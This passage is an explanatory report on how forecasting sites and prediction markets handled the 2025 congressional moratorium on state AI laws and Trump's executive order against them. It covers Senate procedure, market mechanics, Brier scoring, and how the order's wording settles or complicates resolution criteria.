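# Forecasts on the 2025 Trump executive order against state AI laws

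## State AI laws, federal preemption and the forecasts on the failed moratorium

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directs federal agencies to act against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress had earlier declined to block those laws. People forecast both Congress's decision and the order on public sites such as Metaculus, which collects probabilities, and Manifold, where users bet play money. The first forecasts were about a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, usually called the moratorium, which Congress considered in the summer of 2025.

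### What was at stake, and who can override a state

The United States had no general federal law on AI in 2025, and the states were writing their own. Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, called for risk assessments and transparency where companies use AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Many of the other laws were narrower, such as Tennessee's, which protected musicians from AI copies of their voices. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

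Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, now the best known of these laws, on 29 September 2025, almost three months after the moratorium failed. The law requires developers of the largest "frontier" models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the background to a Manifold (2025) question about it. If the moratorium had passed in its original form, California could hardly have enforced such a law.

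Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress has used it often, usually to replace state rules with a national one. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* gives the examples of food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them, which Congress had almost never done. Its supporters wanted a single standard instead of fifty different ones. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for that purpose, because states could not act and there would be no national policy as a backstop.

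An executive order has no comparable force. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, and a president's instruction to his own agencies is none of these. An agency can sometimes displace state law with a regulation, but only where Congress has given it the authority. Otherwise, the administration has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The December order relies heavily on litigation, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in federal court (State of AI, *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*). Six months after the signing, the Washington Legal Foundation's blog still held that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise in Congress (WLF 2026).

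### How the forecasting sites arrive at a number

Metaculus users enter probabilities, such as 15%, instead of placing bets, and they can revise them at any time. The site combines the entries into a "community prediction". For a yes-or-no question, this is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a single forecast of 99% barely moves it.

Manifold is a market that uses a play currency called mana (Ṁ). A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of Ṁ0.20 amounts to a probability of 20%. Traders buy mostly from an automated pool of YES and NO shares. In the simplest version of the formula, the price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares, so a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares gives a price of 50%. If someone spends Ṁ100 on YES, the pool adds 100 shares of each kind, then gives the buyer YES shares until the product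 of its YES and NO counts returns to 10,000. The buyer gets 150 YES shares, the pool keeps 50 YES and 200 NO, and the price rises to 80%. In a pool ten times as deep, the same purchase would raise the price only to about 55%. A single determined buyer can therefore set the price in a thin market, at least until someone else trades against it.

Very low and very high prices also call for some caution. A trader who is sure that an event priced at 2% will not happen must tie up Ṁ98 to earn Ṁ2, and may have better uses for the mana. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) notes that it is hard for prediction markets to get close to 100% even on a sure thing. Citing the comparison site Brier.fyi, it also reports that Manifold does worse than other platforms on shared questions but is still calibrated, in that events priced at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. The usual measure of a single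 forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and a 10% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.01.

A forecast is only useful if people can tell whether the event happened, so each question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it ends as yes or no. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally applies them too, so traders are betting partly on the event and partly on that person's interpretation of it.

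### The moratorium in Congress

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package, in May 2025. According to the text Fortune (2025) quoted on 16 May, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who favored a federal standard, told the magazine that he did not know whether the ban could get through Senate procedure. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, noted that late changes had limited the ban to systems in interstate commerce and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

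Moreno's doubt concerned the Byrd Rule. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions from such bills if they do not change spending or revenue, or if they do so only incidentally to another aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised against a minimum-wage increase with large budget effects, because those effects were "merely incidental". The legal site Lawfare argued that the moratorium had an even weaker case. A provision can survive if it is a necessary condition of spending, but the House had attached a ten-year ban on state regulation to $500 million for new computer systems at the Commerce Department.

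The Byrd Rule was the main ground for the forecasts of May and early June, which people gave in words. In *Briefly analyzing the 10-year moratorium amendment*, posted on LessWrong on 28 May, RobertM (2025) found that senators had raised about 85 Byrd Rule objections since 1985 and won 73 of them, and that only one challenged section had survived since 2000. RobertM concluded that the parliamentarian's review would "pretty likely" remove the moratorium before the Senate took up the bill. This was a sensible use of base rates, but senators can rewrite a provision before anyone rules on it, and a count of floor objections is weak evidence of how often rewrites succeed.

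On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the ban as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet access. The law professor Gabriel Weil said in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* that the case against the new version was no longer a "slam dunk", but that the parliamentarian would probably still throw it out. Obsolete reported that Senator John Cornyn and Vice President JD Vance also expected the moratorium to be removed. On 21 June the parliamentarian let it stay. *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate* (Hendrix, 2025) explained that it then needed only a simple majority.

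After the procedural forecast failed, the outcome depended on Republican votes. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans could remove it. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* listed five who had raised concerns: Rick Scott, Josh Hawley, Cornyn, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson. On 26 June the parliamentarian reopened the procedural question, and the drafters narrowed the penalty. Days later Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a weaker, five-year version meant to exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying that Congress should first pass its own protections for children and for privacy online.

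At about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn, Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins that removed the moratorium from the bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 the same day, the House passed it 218–214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

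Accounts differ on how close the moratorium came to passing. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote "a clear rejection" of the federal effort. Kohler (2025), in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, wrote two days after the vote that the moratorium had very nearly become law. Kohler's account fits the last ten days of June better. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a prominent supporter of the moratorium, said afterwards that the near-unanimous count was a way to save face once the cause was lost. A forecaster who gave the moratorium a 5% chance in May and a 35% chance on 22 June would have had good reasons both times, even though it failed.

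### Three questions about one provision

The busiest market was Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), in which 61 traders exchanged about Ṁ120,000. They bet on whether "this provision", the ten-year ban from the House committee, would pass both chambers and be signed by the president before 14 July. The market resolved NO on 16 July. The volume overstates how much the traders staked, because it counts the same mana each time someone trades it. The most successful trader made Ṁ1,770 according to Manifold's August ranking, compared with the Ṁ1,000 that the site gives new users.

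Its traders also argued about the Byrd Rule. One who bought Ṁ400 of NO thought the YES side had overlooked that the Senate would have to overrule its parliamentarian to pass the moratorium, so the question was really whether Republicans would "effectively end the filibuster" for AI preemption. Another replied that winning over some Democrats was more likely than that, though still unlikely. Their reasoning was sound for the House text, but neither considered that the parliamentarian might accept a redrafted provision, which could then pass without Democratic votes. When the redraft appeared, a trader who had sold Ṁ1,646 of YES asked whether that version would count if it passed. This was a good question, since a condition on broadband grants is arguably a different provision from a flat ban, but the vote on 1 July made it moot.

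Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation…?* (2025) did not have that gap. Good Judgment Open, a public site that pools its users' probabilities, opened the question on 6 June, one day after the Senate rewrite. A moratorium would count whatever its length, even if it was tied to federal funding. Senate passage was enough, but it had to be through reconciliation. The last crowd forecast displayed, which is undated, was 3% for yes.

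Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision…?* (2025) opened on 30 June, the day before the Senate vote, and drew 19 forecasters. Its threshold matched the five-year compromise. In a copy from September 2025, the community prediction stood at 0.1%, the lowest value the site allows. By then the bill had been law for two months without a moratorium, so the figure reflects a known outcome. Metaculus had also set the question's one-off "spot" score for 4 July, three days after the Senate vote.

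### When does a penalty become a ban?

A second Manifold market, *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), was loosely worded. It attracted 100 traders and about Ṁ47,000. Its one-sentence rule was that the market would resolve YES if the bill passed "with this 10 year moratorium on ai regulation still there", and NO if Congress removed that part or the bill failed. The rule was clear enough for the House version, but after the Senate replaced the ban with a loss of funding, it was unclear whether "this" moratorium was still there.

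The creator tried to fix the rule while people were trading on it. On 16 June, the creator said the market would resolve YES if the punishment was so harsh that no state would realistically regulate AI, making it a de facto ban, and NO if it merely discouraged regulation. Traders wanted figures, so on 27 June the creator said that a penalty of $500 million or less per state would resolve NO, while $40 billion per state would need further investigation but might count as a ban. If the result was too ambiguous, the creator would probably resolve the market as N/A, which on Manifold cancels the bets.

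The two figures obviously come from the bill, where they are national totals. The Senate text offered the states $500 million in new BEAD money, and the existing pot that might be at risk was $42.5 billion. Spread evenly over fifty states, that is about $10 million and $850 million each. On a literal reading, losing the new money would not have come close to counting as a ban, and losing the old money was slightly above the threshold for a certain NO and far below the only figure that might have meant YES. Manifold uses a language model to write these updates from the creator's comments, so "per state" may be an error in the summary. Without those two words, the figures make sense. The day before, the drafters had changed the text so that a state would risk its share of the $42.5 billion only if it accepted some of the new $500 million, so the smaller figure describes what a state would lose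 by declining the offer.

Even the size of the sum would not have settled whether the penalty amounted to a ban, because its effect depended on the state. According to Obsolete, Montana and New York stood to receive similar amounts of BEAD money, but this came to 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's, so a penalty that was effectively a ban in Montana could be a nuisance in New York. The five-year compromise then made it harder to decide how to resolve a market with "10 year" in its title. On 1 July, with the House still to vote and the market at 1%, the creator reversed a resolution, closed trading and began working out how to settle the market. The creator did not have to rule on these questions because the Senate had removed the provision altogether.

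Later question writers set their criteria in advance, but the criteria differed. Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025) counts a funding condition if more than $10 billion is at stake for a majority of states, and its creator believed that the final Senate text would have qualified. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) has no threshold and counts any federal law that penalizes states for regulating AI. On 19 November 2025, the day a draft executive order leaked, both creators had to explain how a presidential order would affect their markets. An order would not count for the second market, because it is not a law. The creator of the first would count executive action that cost the states enough money, but only after the courts had dealt with it.

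## From the leaked draft to the signing: how the forecasts moved

The idea of pressuring states without going through Congress predated the leaked draft by about four months. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already linked federal funding to a state's AI rules, as Gibson Dunn noted in *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025). One trader in Manifold's market on a federal preemption law asked whether executive action that discouraged states from regulating would count, and the market's creator was inclined to say no. The action plan was a good reason to expect some kind of pressure on the states, but a weaker reason to expect an executive order, since agencies can often change how they award grants without one.

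### The leak

On 17 November, reports emerged that House Republican leaders wanted to preempt state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Congress passes this defense bill every year, so lawmakers often add provisions to it that might fail on their own.

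Trump backed the plan the next day. He wrote on Truth Social that the country must have "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and told Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass a separate bill. He had made no direct public statement about the moratorium in the summer. Duball suggested in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that his open support could persuade some of the moratorium's Republican opponents to support it. The post showed that Trump cared about the issue, but it was only indirect evidence for an executive order, because he was asking for legislation that would make an order less necessary.

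Much stronger evidence came on Wednesday 19 November, when the administration circulated a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", according to *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025). The Information, Reuters and Semafor reported on the draft first. The newsletter Transformer then published the full text in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, with an introduction by Hashim.

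The draft included a detailed plan for carrying it out. The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department would have 90 days to help it choose which ones. Commerce would also make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money. Duball explained that a state could remain eligible for other federal grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce its AI laws during the year in which it sought the funds. The draft also gave tasks to the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. Hashim noticed that its main legal argument, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, closely resembled one that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September.

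A White House official told reporters that discussion of possible orders was "speculation" until the White House announced them. This should hardly have changed anyone's forecast, because an official could truthfully say it even if Trump were going to sign an order the next morning. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *State AI Laws to Be Targeted in Trump Executive Order* (2025) reported that Trump was preparing to sign. SiliconANGLE's *Trump could sign executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025) reported that, according to Politico's sources, he might do so as soon as Friday 21 November.

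Trump did not sign the order on Friday. The White House had scheduled its release for that day but then paused it, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

### The pause and the defense bill

On Monday 24 November, Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) described the order as reportedly on hold. One possible explanation for forecasters to consider was that the White House had floated the idea, disliked the response and was quietly dropping it. The response from Trump's own party was poor. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had opposed preemption, which DeSantis called "a subsidy to Big Tech". Senator Josh Hawley, who had helped defeat the moratorium, blamed industry lobbying for its return.

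The other possibility, which the reporting supports, was that Trump was waiting for Congress. Republicans in Congress had talked him out of releasing the order because they wanted time to find a bill to which they could attach a moratorium, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a news article from early December. The article added that Trump would likely issue the order if they failed.

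If that account is right, the order had become a fallback, so setbacks for preemption in Congress made the order more likely. To take an invented example, suppose that on 24 November a forecaster gave preemption a 25% chance of passing with the NDAA, and put the chance of an order by the end of the year at 15% if it passed and 75% if it failed. The overall chance of an order is then 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 60%. Once the NDAA attempt fails, the forecast rises to 75%, even if the White House has said nothing new.

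The attempt was always likely to fail. Unlike the reconciliation bill that had carried the moratorium, a defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Duball reported that Democrats in Congress firmly opposed the attempt. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Semafor that the states had to take the lead because Washington had not come up with appropriate legislation. The Daily Signal quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying the provision "doesn't have enough support".

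The defense bill text released on Sunday 7 December contained no preemption provision, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. This mostly confirmed what people following the negotiations already knew, since Republicans had dropped the provision earlier. The forecast for an order should have risen several days before the text came out.

The timing of state legislation also favored an order before the new year. Seventeen AI-related state measures were expected to take effect on 1 January, and a frontier AI safety bill was awaiting the New York governor's signature, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). An order could not stop those laws from taking effect, but if the White House wanted to discourage states from enforcing them, it had little reason to wait until spring.

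### What remained uncertain after 8 December

Early on Monday 8 December, Trump wrote, "I will be doing a ONE RULE Executive Order this week." The November reports had relied on unnamed sources, but this was a public promise from the only person who could sign the order, and it gave a timeframe. In Route Fifty's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported preemption, said the coming order reflected the White House's frustration with Congress, which fits the account of the order as a fallback. The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Preemption Order to Threaten Boldest State Law Efforts* (2025) called the order "imminent".

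The date was still somewhat uncertain. The White House had already missed one planned release, and the Republicans who had persuaded Trump to wait in November might have done so again. A forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of an order by the end of December well above 90% and the chance of one by that Friday somewhat lower.

The order's content was harder to predict. The White House had not released the terms, so everyone was working from a draft nearly three weeks old. That week, populists in Trump's MAGA movement brought the White House two drafts of their own, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). The attempt failed, but no outsider could have known on 8 December that it would. This uncertainty mattered little for predicting whether Trump would sign something, but it made it hard to predict whether the order would create a litigation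 task force or put conditions on broadband money.

The wording of a forecasting question also posed a risk. Newspapers wrote that Trump would "preempt" state laws, while Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, said that "no executive order can change" the fact that only Congress has this power. If a question had asked whether Trump would preempt state AI laws by executive order, a strict judge could have resolved it NO on the day he signed the order. Asking whether he would "sign an executive order directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws" would have avoided the problem.

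Trump signed the order on Thursday 11 December, 22 days after the date on the draft. Four days later, DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) described the same sequence of a leak, an apparent pause and another failure in Congress.

### The probabilities on record

Public questions on simply whether Trump would sign an order against state AI laws are hard to find, and probabilities for them from before the signing are even harder to find. The closest is Manifold's *SOAI#10*, a market on whether "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation". It is based on a prediction in the October 2025 State of AI Report and resolves according to the grade that the 2026 edition gives that prediction. If the report gives no grade by the end of 2026, the market's creator will ask Anthropic's best model to judge the exact wording. A signature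 is therefore necessary for YES but does not guarantee it.

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade with real money, had run a market on a much simpler question a year earlier, about a different order. *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024) opened on 9 November 2024 and paid out on YES if Trump repealed or modified President Biden's 2023 order on AI before 1 May 2025. The White House was the source for the outcome, and the market would close early if the event occurred. Traders exchanged $38,220. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, so the outcome was clear. A contract with the same structure on state AI laws, open from July to December 2025, would have shown how much each event moved the forecast.

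Other forecasts come from questions about federal legislation and regulation. The page for Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) showed community predictions for two related questions on 3 November 2025, two weeks before the NDAA plan became public. Manifold's market on a preemption law, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, has prices from 24 November, during the pause, and from the following March.

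| Question | Date of reading | Probability | Forecasters or traders | Would an order against state AI laws count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: a federal bill on AI regulation before 1 January 2026 | 3 Nov 2025 | 1% | 126 | No, it had to be a bill |
| Metaculus: a law, regulation or order mandating safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 | 3 Nov 2025 | 25% | 108 | Only if it also required safety checks |
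| Manifold: a federal preemption law by 3 January 2027 | 24 Nov 2025 | 38% | 6 | No, the creator ruled this out on 19 November |
| Manifold: the same market | 24 Mar 2026 | 24% | 13 | No |
| Manifold: an "unconstitutional" order to ban state AI legislation | 18 Apr 2026 | 82% | 34 | Yes, if the grader also accepts the rest of the wording |

The 82% is the only figure here for an order of this kind, and it dates from four months after the signing. By then traders knew Trump had signed an order, so they were betting on whether the grader would judge it both unconstitutional and a ban. One buyer at 81% cited the signing as a reason. The price therefore doesn't measure what people expected in November.

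The 38% comes from the right period, but it is a market price for a law passing, not for an order being signed. Six traders set it, and any one of them could have moved it a long way. If the order was a fallback for a law, the price is not even a rough substitute for a forecast of the order, because the defeat of preemption in the NDAA should have lowered the chance of a law and raised the chance of an order.

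The fall to 24% by March 2026 is consistent with that defeat, but two readings are not enough to tell when the price fell or why. Four months had passed, leaving Congress less time to act. Trump had also signed the order, which could have pushed the price either way. It told the White House to prepare a preemption bill for Congress, which might have raised the price, but it also gave supporters of preemption some of what they wanted without a bill. None of the readings shows whether the November pause lowered anyone's forecast of an order, or how much the 8 December post raised it.

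### Why the deadline matters

The 1% on Metaculus and the 38% on Manifold are forecasts of different events, since a bill that regulates AI need not preempt the states. They also have different deadlines. On 3 November, Congress had 58 days left before the Metaculus deadline, while on 24 November it had more than 13 months left before Manifold's. The gap between the two forecasts may therefore not reflect a disagreement about Congress.

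The same effect applies to an executive order. Suppose, again with invented figures, that from 19 November there was a 20% chance each week that Trump would sign if he had not already done so. The chance that he would sign within *n* weeks is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which gives 20% for the first week, 74% for the six weeks to 31 December and 99% for 20 weeks. A forecaster who was almost certain that Trump would eventually sign should still have bet against a signing in the first week.

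In reality, the weekly chance varied. It was probably high on 20 November, when Politico's sources were talking about a Friday signing, then close to zero while Trump waited for Congress, and very high after 8 December. A delay like this lowers forecasts with early deadlines the most. Once the White House had paused the order, a forecast for "by 30 November" should have fallen to a few percent. A forecast for "by 31 December" should have fallen only a little, and one for "by the end of Trump's term" hardly at all.

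### Scoring an early, a middle and a late forecast

There are no recorded pre-signing probabilities to score, so the forecasts here are invented too. The question is whether Trump will sign an executive order against state AI laws by 31 December 2025. A forecaster says 30% on 18 November, after the post that asked Congress to act, then 60% on 24 November, during the pause, and 95% on 9 December, after the "ONE RULE" post. Trump signed on 11 December, so the outcome is 1, and the Brier scores are:

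- 18 November: (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49
- 24 November: (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16
- 9 December: (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025

The simple average is about 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% throughout. If the site weights each forecast by how long it stood, the average is slightly worse, at about 0.23. The first forecast stood for 6 days, the second for 15 and the third for 2, so the calculation is (6 × 0.49 + 15 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.0025) ÷ 23. The last forecast scored very well, but it has little effect on the weighted average because it came so late. It also took little skill, since Trump had already announced what he was going to do.

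The same forecast can score well or badly depending on the question's deadline. Suppose that on 20 November, amid reports that the order would be signed the next day, two people each gave a 70% chance of a signing by their question's deadline. The person whose deadline was 31 December scored (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09. The person whose deadline was 30 November scored (0 − 0.70)² = 0.49, because the order had not been signed by then.

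## What the order says and which forecast questions it settled

Trump's signature settled any question that was only about whether he would sign an order against state AI laws. Questions about preemption, a ban or a moratorium depended on the order's text, which covers about three pages of the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. The order gives no instructions to states, and *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump’s Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) describes it as essentially a list of tasks for federal agencies.

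### The instructions, section by section

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up the AI Litigation Task Force. The task force's only job is to contest state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. That policy, stated in a single sentence, is to keep the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. In court, the task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. Inconsistency with the policy helps determine which laws the government challenges, but it is not a legal argument against them. As the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out, an executive order does not give the government a right to sue, so each case must rest on a federal statute or the Constitution.

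The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. It had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws to refer to the task force. At a minimum, this meant laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Gibson Dunn thinks the first category refers to Colorado. The administration's position is that a hiring model's recommendations become less truthful when a company adjusts them to comply with a state's discrimination rules. The order does not define "onerous", so forecasting whether a particular law would be on the list mostly meant predicting what Commerce would decide.

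By the same date, Commerce had to issue a notice making states with onerous laws ineligible for "non-deployment" BEAD money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". This is money that states do not need for building the networks themselves, and Gibson Dunn puts it at about $20 billion for all states. The instruction on other grants is weaker. Agencies must assess their discretionary programs and determine whether they may require states not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, to agree not to enforce it. The order sets no deadline for this, and an agency could comply by concluding that it has no such power.

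The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national standard for AI model reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. It has 90 days to do so, starting when Commerce publishes its list. If Commerce had published on its 11 March deadline, the FCC would have had until 9 June, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that only the Justice Department met its deadline. Anyone forecasting whether the FCC would act by a fixed date therefore also had to forecast when Commerce would publish. The FCC could also comply with the order by opening the proceeding and then deciding against a standard.

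The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to issue a policy statement. The statement had to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs.

Section 8 directs the president's science adviser and his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, David Sacks, to prepare a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. It sets no deadline. They may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The exceptions also include "other topics as shall be determined".

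These exceptions apply only to the proposed bill. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one, although State of AI summarizes it as carving out child safety, data center permitting and procurement laws. At the signing ceremony, Sacks said the administration would not target child safety laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. His statement may be a good guide to what the administration will do, but a question asking whether the order "exempts" child safety laws would still have been hard to resolve.

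### What changed after the leak

The November draft gave each agency broadly the same task and the same deadline as the final order, so a forecaster who still relied on the draft on 8 December would have been right about every agency.

The main addition was the list of exceptions in section 8. The draft had asked for a bill preempting all state AI laws that conflicted with the policy. Gibson Dunn attributes the exceptions to intense pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida, and Mintz's *Federal Takeover of AI Governance* (2025) also interprets the revisions as an attempt to head off opposition. The final version adds that a national framework should protect children, copyrights and communities and prevent censorship. It also gives Congress a larger role. Trump wrote in the draft that his administration "will act" to ensure a national standard, which the final order changes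 to "must act with the Congress". The final order's measures against state laws apply until a national standard exists.

Other changes softened the language. The title changed from "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" to "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which Broadband Breakfast's *Summary of Differences Between Draft and Final AI Executive Order* also considers softer. The draft told the task force to challenge "State AI laws" without qualification, while the final order limits it to laws inconsistent with the policy. This is a weak limit because the policy is so general. The final order also adds the word "onerous" to its description of the laws that can cost a state its BEAD money, and Commerce may also name state laws that promote innovation.

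The draft described California's SB 53 as a burdensome law based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, and blamed state laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The White House dropped this attack on California, and the final order mentions only Colorado, as DLA Piper noted. A question on whether the order would name SB 53 would have looked like a safe YES in November but resolved NO. SB 53 was still at risk, because the First Amendment clause and the proposed FCC standard both concern the kind of disclosures it requires. Bateman and colleagues expected the administration to scrutinize it anyway.

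At least one change from the draft made the order tougher. In *Rumored Trump EO*, a LessWrong transcription of the draft, a state that wanted a discretionary grant might have to promise not to enforce its AI laws "during any year" in which it received the money. The final order refers to the grant's "performance period", which can last several years. The poster made the transcription with ChatGPT and warned of possible mistakes, so very small differences in wording may not be reliable, but this one is probably real.

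Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* pointed out that the draft did not directly preempt or invalidate any state law, and none of the revisions changed that.

### Targeting, preempting, banning

A question on whether Trump would "sign an order targeting state AI laws" resolves YES based on the order's text alone. The order creates a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws, and it criticizes one of them by name. The resolution doesn't depend on whether the task force files or wins any cases.

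On a strict reading, the answer to whether the order "preempts state AI laws" is NO. Four sections use the word, but each refers to possible preemption by something other than the order: existing federal regulations in section 3, an FCC standard in section 6, the FTC Act in section 7, and a future act of Congress in section 8. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the order does not purport to preempt state laws itself. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* likewise concludes that it does not "itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law".

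The FTC clause comes closest, because it assumes that the FTC Act already preempts some state laws. But Gibson Dunn explains that a policy statement does not have the force of law, and the Brennan Center adds that courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. If the FTC announces that a Colorado rule is preempted, Colorado can keep enforcing it until a court agrees with the FTC.

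A slight change in a question's wording can reverse the answer. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) accurately describes the order as "aimed at preempting" state regulation. "Will Trump sign an order aimed at preempting state AI laws?" therefore resolves YES, but "Will Trump preempt state AI laws by executive order?" should resolve NO. Many traders would probably have missed the difference. One trader who bought YES in Manifold's *SOAI#10* market wrote that the order "explicitly preempts state AI laws".

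"Bans state AI laws" is further from the order's text, but closer to some of the headlines, such as *Trump signs executive order banning states from regulating AI companies* (Miller, 2025), from the news service MLex, and *Trump signs order to block states from regulating AI* (Fischler), from Stateline. Both reporters were more careful in their first sentences, where Miller wrote that the order was "aimed at limiting" the states and Fischler that it "aims to preempt" them. States could pass and enforce the same laws on 12 December as on 10 December, and Gibson Dunn advised companies to keep complying. If a question's resolution criteria had relied on "credible media reports", someone could have used the headlines to argue for YES, whereas criteria based on the order's text would have given a clear NO.

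*SOAI#10* has this problem because its title contains the word "ban". One trader argued that the threats to sue states and withhold money amounted to a ban in practice. State of AI, whose grade is meant to settle the market, writes that the order "litigates rather than bans" and that the distinction will matter for grading. State of AI's page also words the prediction more strictly than the market does, requiring an order "that SCOTUS [the Supreme Court] finds unconstitutional". Under that wording, a trader could lose even if the order does amount to an unconstitutional ban.

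"A moratorium is in place" also resolves NO on the day of the signing, because a moratorium suspends something for a time and the order suspends no state law. Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) nevertheless describes the order as working "through a moratorium". A state that accepted a grant in return for not enforcing its laws would be suspending them itself, and other states could keep enforcing theirs. Whether enough pressure of this kind could amount to a moratorium depends on the question's criteria.

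### Two markets that ruled on executive action

The creators of two Manifold markets ruled on executive action on 19 November and came to different conclusions.

Eric Neyman's market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, is about whether "a federal law that preempts state-level AI regulation" will pass by the end of the current Congress. Neyman interprets preemption broadly. A law counts even if it penalizes states for passing or enforcing AI regulations instead of banning those regulations, preempts only some kinds of AI regulation, or also contains federal AI rules. It must specifically address AI regulation and explicitly preempt state law. A federal safety law that overrode conflicting state rules only through the Supremacy Clause would not count.

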